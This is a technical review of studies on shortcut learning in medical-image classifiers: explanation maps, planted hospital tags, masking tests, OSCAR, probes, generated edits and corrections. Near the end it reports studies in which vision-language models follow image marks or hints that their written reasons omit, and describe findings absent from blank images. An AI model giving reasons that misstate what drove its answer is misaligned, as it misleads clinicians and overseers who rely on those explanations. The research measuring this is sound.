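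Changing how people receive the advice may work better than warning them about it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also cites research in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the software forced them to stop and think. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested another approach with 259 clinicians, withholding some potentially harmful predictions instead of explaining them. This reduced the harm from following wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. Withholding also requires identifying the harmful predictions. A knee model that relies on a hospital tag may assign high confidence to wrong predictions, so a filter based on confidence could let them through.

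## Later experiments in which explanations did better

In most of these studies, people judged the explanations by eye. Software that compares many explanations might find traces of a shortcut that people overlook, and methods that Adebayo and colleagues did not test might show a tag more clearly. Researchers have since tried both approaches, using planted signals as well as ones already in their images.

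### What a classifier can find in an explanation

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Shea Cardozo and colleagues (2022) object that the knee experiment's measures (K-SSD, CCM and FAM) use different units for maps, concept scores and rankings of training images, so the results cannot show which type of explanation works best. The measures also have no fixed value that means "no information".

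To demonstrate the second problem, they made up heat maps for a model that relies on a stripe to tell hearts from ovals. One set was ideal by their definition, another was a noisy version of it, and a third was pure noise. The last column gives the team's own score, where 0.5 means no information.

| Invented maps | K-SSD | CCM | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.82 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.70 |
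| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.51 |

The maps of pure noise look excellent if judged by K-SSD alone. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that pairs of random noise images score close to zero on SSIM, the index on which their map measures are based. The results probably differ because of the strength of the noise and how the maps were scaled, so an SSIM of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two experiments.

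The explainer divergence score is the accuracy of a separate classifier that receives one explanation and has to say whether the model behind it relies on the planted signal. The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier, the average error (cross-entropy, in bits) would be

error = 1 − *D*(explanations from faulty models, explanations from normal models)

where *D* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two collections of explanations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Real classifiers seldom came close enough to perfection for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy instead.

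They used two collections of computer-generated pictures, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects), and planted one of three signals in the images: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each, using new images.

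The table gives the accuracy for integrated gradients, one of the methods in the knee experiment. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.04 above or below each value.

| Image explained | dSprites, square | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned class, with signal | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Aligned class, without signal | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
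| Other class, with signal | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Other class, without signal | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, the image has no signal and belongs to a class that never had one in training. Surprisingly, the maps still revealed which models were faulty, weakly on dSprites and almost perfectly on 3dshapes. The invented ideal maps scored only 0.49 in this condition because Cardozo and colleagues had assumed that nothing would distinguish the models.

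A likely reason is that a network that can use an easy signal learns less about the shapes, as in the earlier example of a joint and a tag, and this changes its maps of every image.

The experiment also includes a comparison that the knee study lacked. Differences between random starting points cannot help a classifier identify faulty models it has never seen, so the planted signals changed the maps consistently on these images.

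Rankings of influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89 overall on dSprites and 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. A method that extracts concepts from the network usually did worst, scoring 0.57 to 0.74 across both collections. This method was not TCAV, the concept test that Adebayo and colleagues used.

None of this would help the engineer directly. Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes maps in the bottom row contain no obvious sign that a person could use. The classifier could use them because it had been trained on 140 models already labelled faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all relied on the same signal. Someone able to build that training set for a hospital tag would already know about the tag. The scores do not show how the classifier would perform on a truly unknown signal, which would be absent from its training set.

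### A planted tag on chest films

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) returned to radiographs in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on films from CheXpert, a large public collection. They altered films with a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area that hid the bottom of the film. As in the knee experiment, the researchers added the tag themselves.

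The experiments varied the share of positive training films that carried the signal (0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%) and left the negative films unchanged. The test films carried it in the same proportion. The AUC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 at 100%, so a model that relied on the shortcut would have scored well on an internal test.

Their main measure, *confounder sensitivity*, starts from the 10% of pixels that a map rates most important:

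confounder sensitivity = signal pixels within that top 10% / all signal pixels

A map unrelated to the signal would score about 0.1 on average. Unlike K-SSD, this measure does not lower a map's score for highlighting the heart as well as the tag, so it is fairer when a model uses both. The team also compared each film's maps with and without the signal, since a map should change when the diagnosis does.

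They tested five post-hoc methods on a ResNet-50, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. SHAP did best. It divides the image into patches, hides them in different combinations, and assigns each patch its average effect on the output. On the tagged film in the earlier two-input example, hiding the tag lowers the score by 3 whether or not the joint is already hidden, so SHAP assigns 3 to the tag and 1.6 to the joint, the same values as integrated gradients.

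SHAP detected the tag extremely well but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues think this is because the tag was small enough to fit inside a single patch, while the lines ran through many. Guided backpropagation highlighted the signals about equally whether or not any training film had carried them. This agrees with the knee results, where its maps of tagged films were fairly close to the ideal map even for normal models.

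The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, which is not a post-hoc method. It generates a map for each disease, showing what would have to change for the film to look like the opposite class. The diagnosis is then calculated from that map alone with a simple formula, so the explanation cannot leave out anything the final step uses. Sun and colleagues had helped to develop Attri-Net, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

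The way they selected films also affects what the scores mean. They scored a method only on films where adding or removing the signal changed the model's diagnosis, up to 100 films per test. This guarantees that the signal mattered, but it conflicts with their rule that the ideal sensitivity is 0 for a model trained without the signal. If adding a tag changed that model's answer, an accurate map should highlight the tag. The paper also does not explain why no film met the condition for some tests at 100%, although a model that depended entirely on the signal should have changed its answer on nearly every film.

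The larger difference from the knee experiment is that Sun and colleagues scored how well each map marked a signal that was on the film, which is the situation K-SSD describes. They did not test whether a map of an untagged film could reveal that the model relied on the tag. In the two-input example, SHAP would give a missing tag exactly zero, because hiding an empty corner does not change the model's output.

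Still, their setup is realistic for an engineer who tests the model on films from the hospitals that supplied its training data, since some of those films would carry the tag. Sun and colleagues measured highlighted pixels and left tests with people for later work.

A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), suggests a way to avoid depending on which films are chosen for inspection. Besides a map for each film, the model produces one picture per disease that summarises the features it uses. When the model was trained on CheXpert films with a planted tag, its picture for cardiomegaly clearly showed the text "CXR-ROOM1". An engineer could read this without knowing about the tag or finding a film that carried it.

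The same letters appeared faintly in the picture for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the team had planted the tag only on films with cardiomegaly. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag was a weak clue to both. The lettering was probably legible because it was always in the same place, and a tag that moved around the film might leave only a smear. The engineer in the knee study also has no such picture, because she received an ordinary finished network.

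### When the lungs or the optic disc are hidden

Planted signals let researchers check an explanation against a known answer. Natural signals provide no such answer, but hiding the relevant anatomy can show whether a network still classifies images well without it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection.

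They trained a DenseNet-121 on each of five versions of the images. One version was complete, two had the lungs (or, in eye images, the optic disc) blacked out, and two showed only that region. For each kind of masking, one version followed the region's outline and the other used a rectangle, because a precise outline would still reveal the region's shape.

On the chest films, every network did well on images masked like its own training images. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with a rectangle covering the lungs, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.74. A formula that used only birth year, sex and beam direction reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks trained with the lungs covered were using information beyond those three facts.

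Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better when the lungs were removed from the image than when only the precisely outlined lungs were visible. This suggests that the networks used shortcuts but does not prove it, because some of the evidence outside the lungs is medically relevant. For example, fluid from an effusion can lie beyond the outline, and cardiomegaly is an enlargement of the heart.

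A radiology resident read 75 of the images. Those with the lungs hidden included 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The result is only a rough guide because it comes from one reader and so few images, but a doctor apparently would not recognise most of what the networks used in those images.

The team chose SHAP because of Sun and colleagues' results. On complete films, SHAP maps for cardiomegaly highlighted the heart and, in some patients, a pacemaker. People with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker, but the device does not enlarge the heart. Maps show this kind of shortcut well, as they did with the side markers on COVID-19 films.

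When the lungs were hidden, SHAP highlighted patches at the edge of the film, and the researchers could not identify why. They also warn that a map of one film may miss a signal spread across the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

The eye photographs show how a map can mislead even when it highlights the right place. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a warning sign, but the size of the disc alone is not.

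Networks trained and tested with the disc hidden initially had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while a network that saw only the disc reached 0.78. These results showed no obvious problem. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one class of patients. The disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the size of the visible area strongly affected its output.

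SHAP had highlighted the disc, along with the edge of the photograph, where the three cameras left different traces. A network that measured the cup and one that measured only the disc could both produce the highlighted disc, though it would reassure most doctors. Sourget and colleagues rightly say only that their model could be using disc size. The enlargement test used networks trained on masked images, where the edge of the mask makes size unusually easy to detect, and a network trained on complete photographs may behave differently.

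They also compared embeddings, the 1,024 numbers a network uses to summarise an image just before its final answer. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Image compared with the complete one | Chest films | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Organ hidden, precise outline | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Only the organ visible, precise outline | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Embeddings are weak evidence of a shortcut. The chest figures seem to confirm that the network relied mostly on what lay outside the lungs. The eye figures show the same pattern even more strongly, yet eye photographs without the disc were nearly useless for diagnosis. An image with a small part blacked out may have an embedding similar to the original's just because the two images share most of their pixels.

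In an external test on 22,004 films from the NIH collection, networks trained on films with the lungs masked had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, and those trained on complete films had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72. The test was of limited use because the first group's poor results could be due either to shortcuts that exist only in PadChest or to testing on complete films after training on masked ones.

### Comparing where three models look

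A person looking at an explanation map can recognise a shortcut only if it is visible and looks out of place. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compares models instead of relying on that judgement. The auditor must name a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex or the hospital, but does not need to know how it appears in the image.

The method uses three models:

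- the model under audit
- a baseline that predicts the same diagnosis, trained on data in which the attribute does not predict it
- a model that predicts the attribute itself.

Software makes an attribution map of every test image for each model, divides all the maps into the same regions, and ranks the regions in each map by average importance. It then takes each region's median rank across the images to produce one list of ranks per model.

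If the audited model uses the attribute, its list should resemble that of the attribute model. But the two lists could also agree because both models look at the middle of the chest, as any sensible model would. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the baseline can explain and correlates what is left. Write *r*(A,S) for the correlation between the audited model and the attribute model, and *r*(A,B) and *r*(S,B) for their correlations with the baseline. The result is the partial correlation:

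[*r*(A,S) − *r*(A,B) × *r*(S,B)] / √[(1 − *r*(A,B)²)(1 − *r*(S,B)²)]

For example, when *r*(A,B) is 0.8 and *r*(S,B) is 0.6, an *r*(A,S) of 0.5 gives a partial correlation of 0.02/0.48, or about 0.04, so the baseline accounts for nearly all of the resemblance between the audited model and the attribute model. An *r*(A,S) of 0.8 gives a partial correlation of about 0.67, so the audited model shares something with the attribute model that the baseline lacks. Mapping each region's contribution to the partial correlation shows where the shortcut may be.

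The researchers tested OSCAR on chest films from CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the diagnosis and sex as the attribute. In the audited model's 10,000 training films, all but 25 of the 5,000 patients with an effusion were women, and all but 25 of the 5,000 without one were men. The baseline's training films were split equally among the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. The researchers ran similar tests on photographs of faces (blond hair and gender) and on brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex).

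| Images | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Chest films | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Brain scans | 0.89 | not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. When the team added exceptions to the training data, such as men with effusions, the partial correlation fell to around zero on the chest films and below zero on the faces, while accuracy improved in the group where it had been lowest. This result is more convincing than the high values because it shows that the measure followed the strength of the shortcut. The measure was also stable when the team retrained the face models from other random starting points.

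A second check separates the information a model contains from the information it uses, the distinction that mattered for the pneumonia detector. A simple classifier could predict a chest patient's sex from the internal features of the audited ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced baseline with an AUC of 0.91. Both models contained information about sex, but only the audited one failed badly on the exceptional groups.

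On the faces, the maps highlighted the lower part of the face, where one would expect signs of gender, but on the chest films they were diffuse. The researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the reason. The maps don't establish this, because they show only where two models agree, not what either detects there.

Using the maps to correct the models produced a similar contrast between face images and chest X-rays. The team weakened the trained network's response to the suspect regions and strengthened its response to the others. For ResNet-50, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% on the face images but only from 26% to 30% on the chest X-rays. For Inception-V3, it fell slightly on the chest X-rays, from 35% to 33%. Either the shortcut in the chest X-rays was not confined to a distinct region, or the maps did not find that region.

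The significance test probably makes the results look more certain than they are. It shuffles as many as 256 regions of a map as if each were independent. But the main experiments used Grad-CAM, which produces a grid of only 7 by 7 squares for a ResNet-50 at this image size, so 256 regions cannot all be independent.

Averaging over a whole collection can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In a follow-up from the same team, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the contributions for each image and sort the images into groups with similar maps. They tested five collections, including CheXpert, and found that a single collection could contain several patterns with different error rates. An auditor could inspect the group with the most errors first.

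They also point out that a region counts towards the shortcut when both models rank it higher than the baseline would predict, or when both rank it *lower*. A bright square on such a map can therefore mark a region to which both models give little weight.

For knees, OSCAR could use the clinical centre as the attribute, since the Osteoarthritis Initiative records it. The engineer would only have to suspect that the centre matters, without knowing about any tag, but she would need the training data and two further models. The method would also fail on the knee films with the planted tag, because every tagged film was grade 2 and every grade 2 film had the tag. A balanced baseline would require tagged films of the other grades, which someone would have to make.

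### How much of the disagreement is real

These experiments used the word "detect" for different tasks. The table sets out what each one assumed.

| Test | Signal on the explained image? | What the investigators needed first | What counted as detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, K-SSD | Yes | Position of the signal | Map resembles the ideal map |
| Adebayo and colleagues, CCM | No | A normal model | Maps of the two models differ |
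| *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* | Both, scored separately | 140 models labelled faulty or normal | A classifier identifies the faulty models |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Position of the signal | Map highlights the signal's pixels |
| Sourget and colleagues | Natural signals, not known in advance | Outline of the relevant anatomy | AUC stays high with the anatomy hidden |
| OSCAR | Attribute present in every image | Attribute labels and a balanced model | Maps agree beyond the baseline |

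The results of Sun and colleagues mostly fit with those of the knee study, and they note that the weakness of gradient-based methods agrees with earlier work. Both studies found that some maps mark a visible tag when the investigators know where to look. Guided backpropagation is the only method tested in both, and both sets of results suggest that it can highlight a tag the model does not use. The good results for SHAP narrow the 2022 conclusion, because the four attribution methods in the knee study were all based on gradients. However, those results do not show how SHAP would perform on an untagged film.

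OSCAR and the masking experiments don't contradict the knee study either, because neither relies on a person's reading of one map. OSCAR uses a suspected attribute and two more models, and the masking experiments use new tests on altered images. The engineer in the knee study had none of these.

Only the explainer divergence scores conflict with a 2022 finding under similar conditions. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from CCM that maps of images without the signal do not indicate an unknown fault. Cardozo and colleagues tested one of the same methods, also on images without the signal, and found that the maps did contain information about such a fault. Their result is stronger on this point because it rests on 100 models of each kind and accounts for ordinary variation between them. The CCM values for the knee had also given little support to Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion.

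The conflict is only about what information the maps contain. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot see it. Their pictures were much simpler than radiographs, and accuracy in the hardest condition ranged from 0.59 on one collection to 1.00 on the other, so the results do not reliably predict what would happen with knees. Finding out would require training many knee models on several kinds of planted signal, training a classifier with all but one kind, and testing it on models that rely on the kind left out.

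## Pretrained X-ray models: finding and correcting shortcuts

Most of the models so far learned one task from one set of films. Many developers now start from a *pretrained encoder*, a network already trained on many films that turns each new one into an embedding. They leave the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and train only a small classifier, called a head, to predict a diagnosis from the embedding. One encoder can serve many heads. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes one frozen encoder, Rad-DINO, that supplies embeddings for eight chest findings. It also measures how well Rad-DINO's features predict the patient's sex, race and X-ray view.

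Suppose an encoder reduces each knee film to two numbers, one for joint damage and one for the hospital tag. A head trained on films from hospitals where the tag is correlated with osteoarthritis will give weight to both. A fracture-detection head trained on films from the same hospitals will also use the tag if fractures are more common at one of them. The encoder makes the shortcut available to every head, but each head learns from its own training films whether to use it.

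An encoder can also encourage shortcuts by leaving out signs of disease. If small osteophytes barely affect the embedding, the head has little besides the tag to use. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that frozen embeddings can lose the signs of small lesions. Its experiments also show that unwanted information is hard to erase. After the researchers removed everything about patients' demographic groups that a linear classifier could use, nonlinear classifiers still recovered some demographic information.

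### Probes inside MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts inside MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They used *probes*, small classifiers that test what can be predicted from the output of individual layers in a frozen network. They attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, with one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. Each probe averaged the layer's output over the image and predicted a disease with a single linear layer.

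Pedersen and colleagues hoped that the depth at which a probe's predictions became confident would indicate the kind of shortcut. Boland and colleagues had planted artificial shortcuts in other networks and found that noise spread over the whole image showed up in early layers, while a red square showed up in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expected a scanner's noise pattern to show up early and a chest drain to show up later. Doctors insert this tube to treat a pneumothorax, so it often appears on the films of patients who have already been diagnosed.

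| Disease and collection | Suspected shortcut | Overall AUC | AUC within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH | Chest drain | 0.839 | 0.840 with a drain, 0.812 without |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | Scanner | 0.905 | 0.917 Imaging Dynamics, 0.893 Philips |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | Scanner | 0.875 | 0.852 Imaging Dynamics, 0.801 Philips |

On the NIH films, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, mostly for films with a pneumothorax. Among films without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when there was a drain. Pedersen and colleagues take this as a sign of a localised shortcut, but the evidence is weak. Confidence here is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so it does not show whether the drain pushed the prediction towards disease. Confidence also rose at block 13 for the cardiomegaly probes, in a test with no drain labels and no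 clear sign of a shortcut. A late rise may just mark the depth at which the encoder forms useful features.

The drain also made much less difference to MedCLIP's AUC than to that of a network in an earlier study of the same collection. Pedersen and colleagues cite that network, by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, as scoring 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. MedCLIP may rely less on drains, or errors in the drain labels may have hidden part of the difference. Software had produced the drain labels for films without a pneumothorax, and it reported a drain on 46% of those in the test set, which seems implausibly many. It also missed drains on three of the handful of films that the team inspected by eye.

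The last row of the table is the best evidence of a scanner effect. Pneumothorax appeared in 0.64% of the training films from the Philips scanner and 0.08% of those from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. The overall AUC of 0.875 is higher than the AUC for either scanner, the same pattern as in the pooled pneumonia and mammography tests. Philips supplied 78 of the 82 test films with a pneumothorax but only about half of the films without one, so ranking films by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. Cardiomegaly was almost equally common on the two scanners, and its overall AUC falls between the AUCs for each scanner.

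The patients imaged on the Philips machine may have been sicker, which could explain the pattern without a shortcut. The Imaging Dynamics figure is also based on only four diseased films. The probes became confident by the third block, as they would for scanner noise, but the Imaging Dynamics films also carried an "R" marker in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the noise or the marker was the cause. Covering the marker and rerunning the probes would be a simple way to find out.

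### Adding a disease to a film

Changing the film is a more direct test of what a finished model uses. The image generators in the COVID-19 study changed lungs, markers and borders at once. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool meant to add one disease without changing the rest of the film.

The user supplies a chest film and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool adds random noise to an encoded version of the film. A generator trained on chest films and their reports then removes the noise step by step, guided by the description. The added noise leaves enough of the original to preserve most of the patient's anatomy. In the experiments, the team only added diseases to films with no recorded finding, and did not remove diseases or edit hospital tags or side markers.

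Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in the preprint that this study included no real films for comparison, which could have inflated the result. For the journal version, they mixed 504 edited films with real ones, and the readers judged 97% of the edited films realistic. For six diseases, the readers found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. The tool was less reliable for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the team dropped both.

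The edits were less selective than these figures suggest. The heart looked enlarged in 92% of the films to which the tool had added oedema, as expected, since heart failure can cause both. But it also looked enlarged in 35% to 50% of the films edited to add each of the other diseases, so a model that gives such a film a higher score for cardiomegaly may be right.

The team tested two models from the TorchXRayVision library and two larger pretrained models, ELIXR-B and Ark+. Adding one disease changed every model's scores for all the others. The team measured each change by how many percentile points a film moved up the model's ranking. ELIXR-B's scores changed most, with rises of 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and oedema. Ark+'s scores changed least, but a lung mass still raised its scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 points. Scores changed more in the TorchXRayVision model trained on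 several collections than in the one trained only on NIH films, so more varied training data did not prevent the problem.

These models do not keep the diseases separate, but that is not quite the same fault as relying on a hospital tag, because a second disease can have a real medical connection to the first. Percentiles can also exaggerate a change, because healthy films may have such similar scores that a tiny increase moves one past many others. Cooke and colleagues add that the edits may leave traces people cannot see. Running films through the tool without adding a disease would show how much such traces affect the models' scores.

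The team then trained a new model on real NIH films and edited versions of them. The table compares its AUC with that of the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real NIH films.

| Disease | NIH: real only, with edits | CheXpert: real only, with edits | PadChest: real only, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.907, 0.950 | 0.734, 0.798 | 0.890, 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766, 0.901 | 0.702, 0.762 | 0.762, 0.796 |
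| Pleural effusion | 0.862, 0.909 | 0.822, 0.851 | 0.832, 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678, 0.746 | 0.525, 0.549 | 0.664, 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820, 0.922 | not recorded | 0.784, 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810, 0.854 | 0.565, 0.578 | 0.841, 0.833 |

The new model did better than the older one in every comparison except lung masses on PadChest. Weaker reliance on other diseases may explain only part of the improvement. The older model was a public one with its own split of the NIH films, and other differences in training could also have affected the scores. The generator was trained on films taken in Boston, so the edited films also added outside information. Ark+, which was trained on far more real films, still did better than the new model for most diseases on both external collections, with an AUC of 0.899 for oedema on CheXpert.

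Repeating the editing test gave more direct evidence. Adding one disease now had little effect on most of the new model's other scores. But the model now tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. Every edited training film had exactly one added disease, so the model had learned to treat the presence of one as evidence against the rest. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same film to prevent this.

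### Correcting the scores and leaving the encoder alone

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, and a hospital that buys one may not be able to do it. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) correct the head's scores instead. They observe that ordinary training teaches a model how common the disease is in each group. That is why, in the North and South example, a knee with an uninformative appearance got 60% at one hospital and 20% at the other.

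The correction replaces each group's own rate with a common one. If π_g is the disease rate in group *g* and π* is the common rate, then in terms of odds:

corrected odds = original odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π_g / (1 − π_g)]

With a common rate of 40%, that knee gets 40% at both hospitals. The knee that strongly suggested osteoarthritis, which previously got 99% and 93%, now gets 97% at both. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve to each group's validation films, weighting them so that diseased and healthy films count equally.

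They tested this on pneumothorax and chest drains in CheXpert. In the training films, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. The table gives each model's AUC on two tests. In the "drain helps" test, the films with a pneumothorax show a drain and the others do not. In the "drain misleads" test, this is reversed.

| Model | Drain helps: before, after | Drain misleads: before, after |
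|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995, 0.73 | 0.23, 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.89 |

Before correction, DenseNet-121 rated a healthy film with a drain as more likely to show disease than a diseased film without one 77% of the time. Afterwards, it did equally well whether the drain was helpful or misleading. The correction seems to have gone too far with the two frozen encoders, because these models did better when the drain was misleading than when it was helpful. Kina and Petersen's main measure, the harmonic mean of the AUCs for the two conditions, still improved. The test set was small, with 25 films for each combination of drain and disease.

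Kina and Petersen conclude that the trained DenseNet still held diagnostic information and that the head was the main bottleneck. An AUC of 0.73 on misleading films supports the first conclusion, since a network that detected only drains could not have scored that high, but it does not show that the encoder was undamaged. The correction preserves the ranking of films within each group, so it cannot make a model better at comparing two patients who both have drains.

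This correction requires knowing whether each new film contains a drain. Kina and Petersen also developed a version that needs drain labels only during training. It penalises the head when diseased films with and without drains get different average scores, and does the same for healthy films. On MedImageInsight, this version gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89. With either version, if the disease is more common in one group than the other, the scores no longer match the actual rate in each group.

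### Separating the disease from the shortcut

*Feature disentanglement* changes the encoder itself. It divides the embedding into two parts, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the known shortcut, and trains the network to predict each from its own part. Training also penalises any statistical dependence between them:

total loss = prediction error + λ × dependence(*z*₁, *z*₂)

A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the two parts independent. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ten approaches, including three ways of measuring dependence. It also tested adversarial training, which trains a classifier to recover the shortcut and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often.

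On CheXpert, the disease was pleural effusion and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The two matched in 95% of the training films. The reversed test flips that association, so a model that relies on sex should do badly on it. The fourth column of the table shows how accurately another classifier could predict sex from the part of the embedding meant for the disease. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training method | AUC, balanced test | AUC, reversed test | Sex predicted from disease features | Training time |
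|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement in AUC, although the rebalanced model's disease features still contained a good deal of information about sex. A developer who cares only about the diagnosis could reasonably stop there.

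Disentanglement added more on eye scans, where the shortcut Müller and Berens introduced was a filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail across the whole image. Of their tests, this one is closest to a trace left by a scanner. The AUC on the reversed test was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both rebalancing and distance correlation. The benefit appeared only when the filter and the disease matched in about 90% or more of the training images, whereas several methods helped on the chest films at 70% to 85%.

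These methods need a label for the shortcut on every training film, and rebalancing also needs at least a few films that break the pattern. They work only on shortcuts the developer has thought of, and the model may switch to another shortcut, as with the COVID-19 films.

### Models that answer in words

Some pretrained models answer written questions about an image in words. They can read lettering on a film and give reasons for their answers. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions with medical images from six collections. Across 13 open model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with everything provided and 54.0% without the image, compared with about 22% for guessing. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

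To test visual cues, the team removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images and asked the same questions again. Another model judged whether the original written reasons had mentioned or used the mark. The table's third column gives the share of those cases in which the answer was right with the mark and wrong without it.

| Model family | Reasons that mentioned or used the mark | Of those, right only with the mark | Change in accuracy without the mark |
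|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 13.8% | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.6% | 4.6% | −0.8 points |
| MedGemma | 41.4% | 4.9% | +0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.1% | −1.2 points |

MedGemma's reasons mentioned the marks most often, yet its accuracy did not fall without them. The GPT-5.4 models' reasons mentioned them half as often, but these models lost slightly more accuracy without them. Written reasons were a poor guide to how much a model depended on a mark. Unlike hospital tags, these arrows pointed at the relevant finding. Wang and colleagues list view markers and the visual style of a hospital or scanner as possible cues, but did not test them.

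Text that gave away the answer was rare, with 65 high-risk cases. One was an abdominal X-ray showing a filter in a large vein, with the filter's brand name visible. A model identified the device correctly and cited its shape and position. The model got the question wrong when the team removed the whole image, but this does not show whether it had used the shape or the brand name. Erasing only the name would have been a better test.

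Experiments on ordinary images show more clearly that a model's written reasons can leave out a cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 pictures of coloured shapes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had described correctly, and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model chose that answer for 44 pictures, and for 40 of those its reasons did not mention the marks.

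Adding a misleading written hint raised the number of wrong answers to 49. In its reasons, the model now mentioned at least one of the two cues in 43 of those cases, but it mentioned the marks in the image in only eight. Asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not stop it from following them. It still gave wrong answers for 39 of 40 pictures, though it acknowledged a cue each time. Models differ greatly in how often they follow the image marks, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 8 of 48 pictures.

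A model's written explanation can also describe findings that are not in the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that several models, given a blank image and a question about a heart attack, confidently described ECG findings that fitted their answers. An explanation that mentions joint-space narrowing therefore does not prove that the model used the joint in the image.

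### From chests to knees

Researchers are starting to use pretrained models on knee films too. Ullah and Kim, for example, used a vision-language approach for their KL grader. But none of the experiments in this section used knees, and how strongly a pretrained encoder responds to a drain or an added lung mass is weak evidence of how it would respond to the traces a clinic leaves on its knee films.

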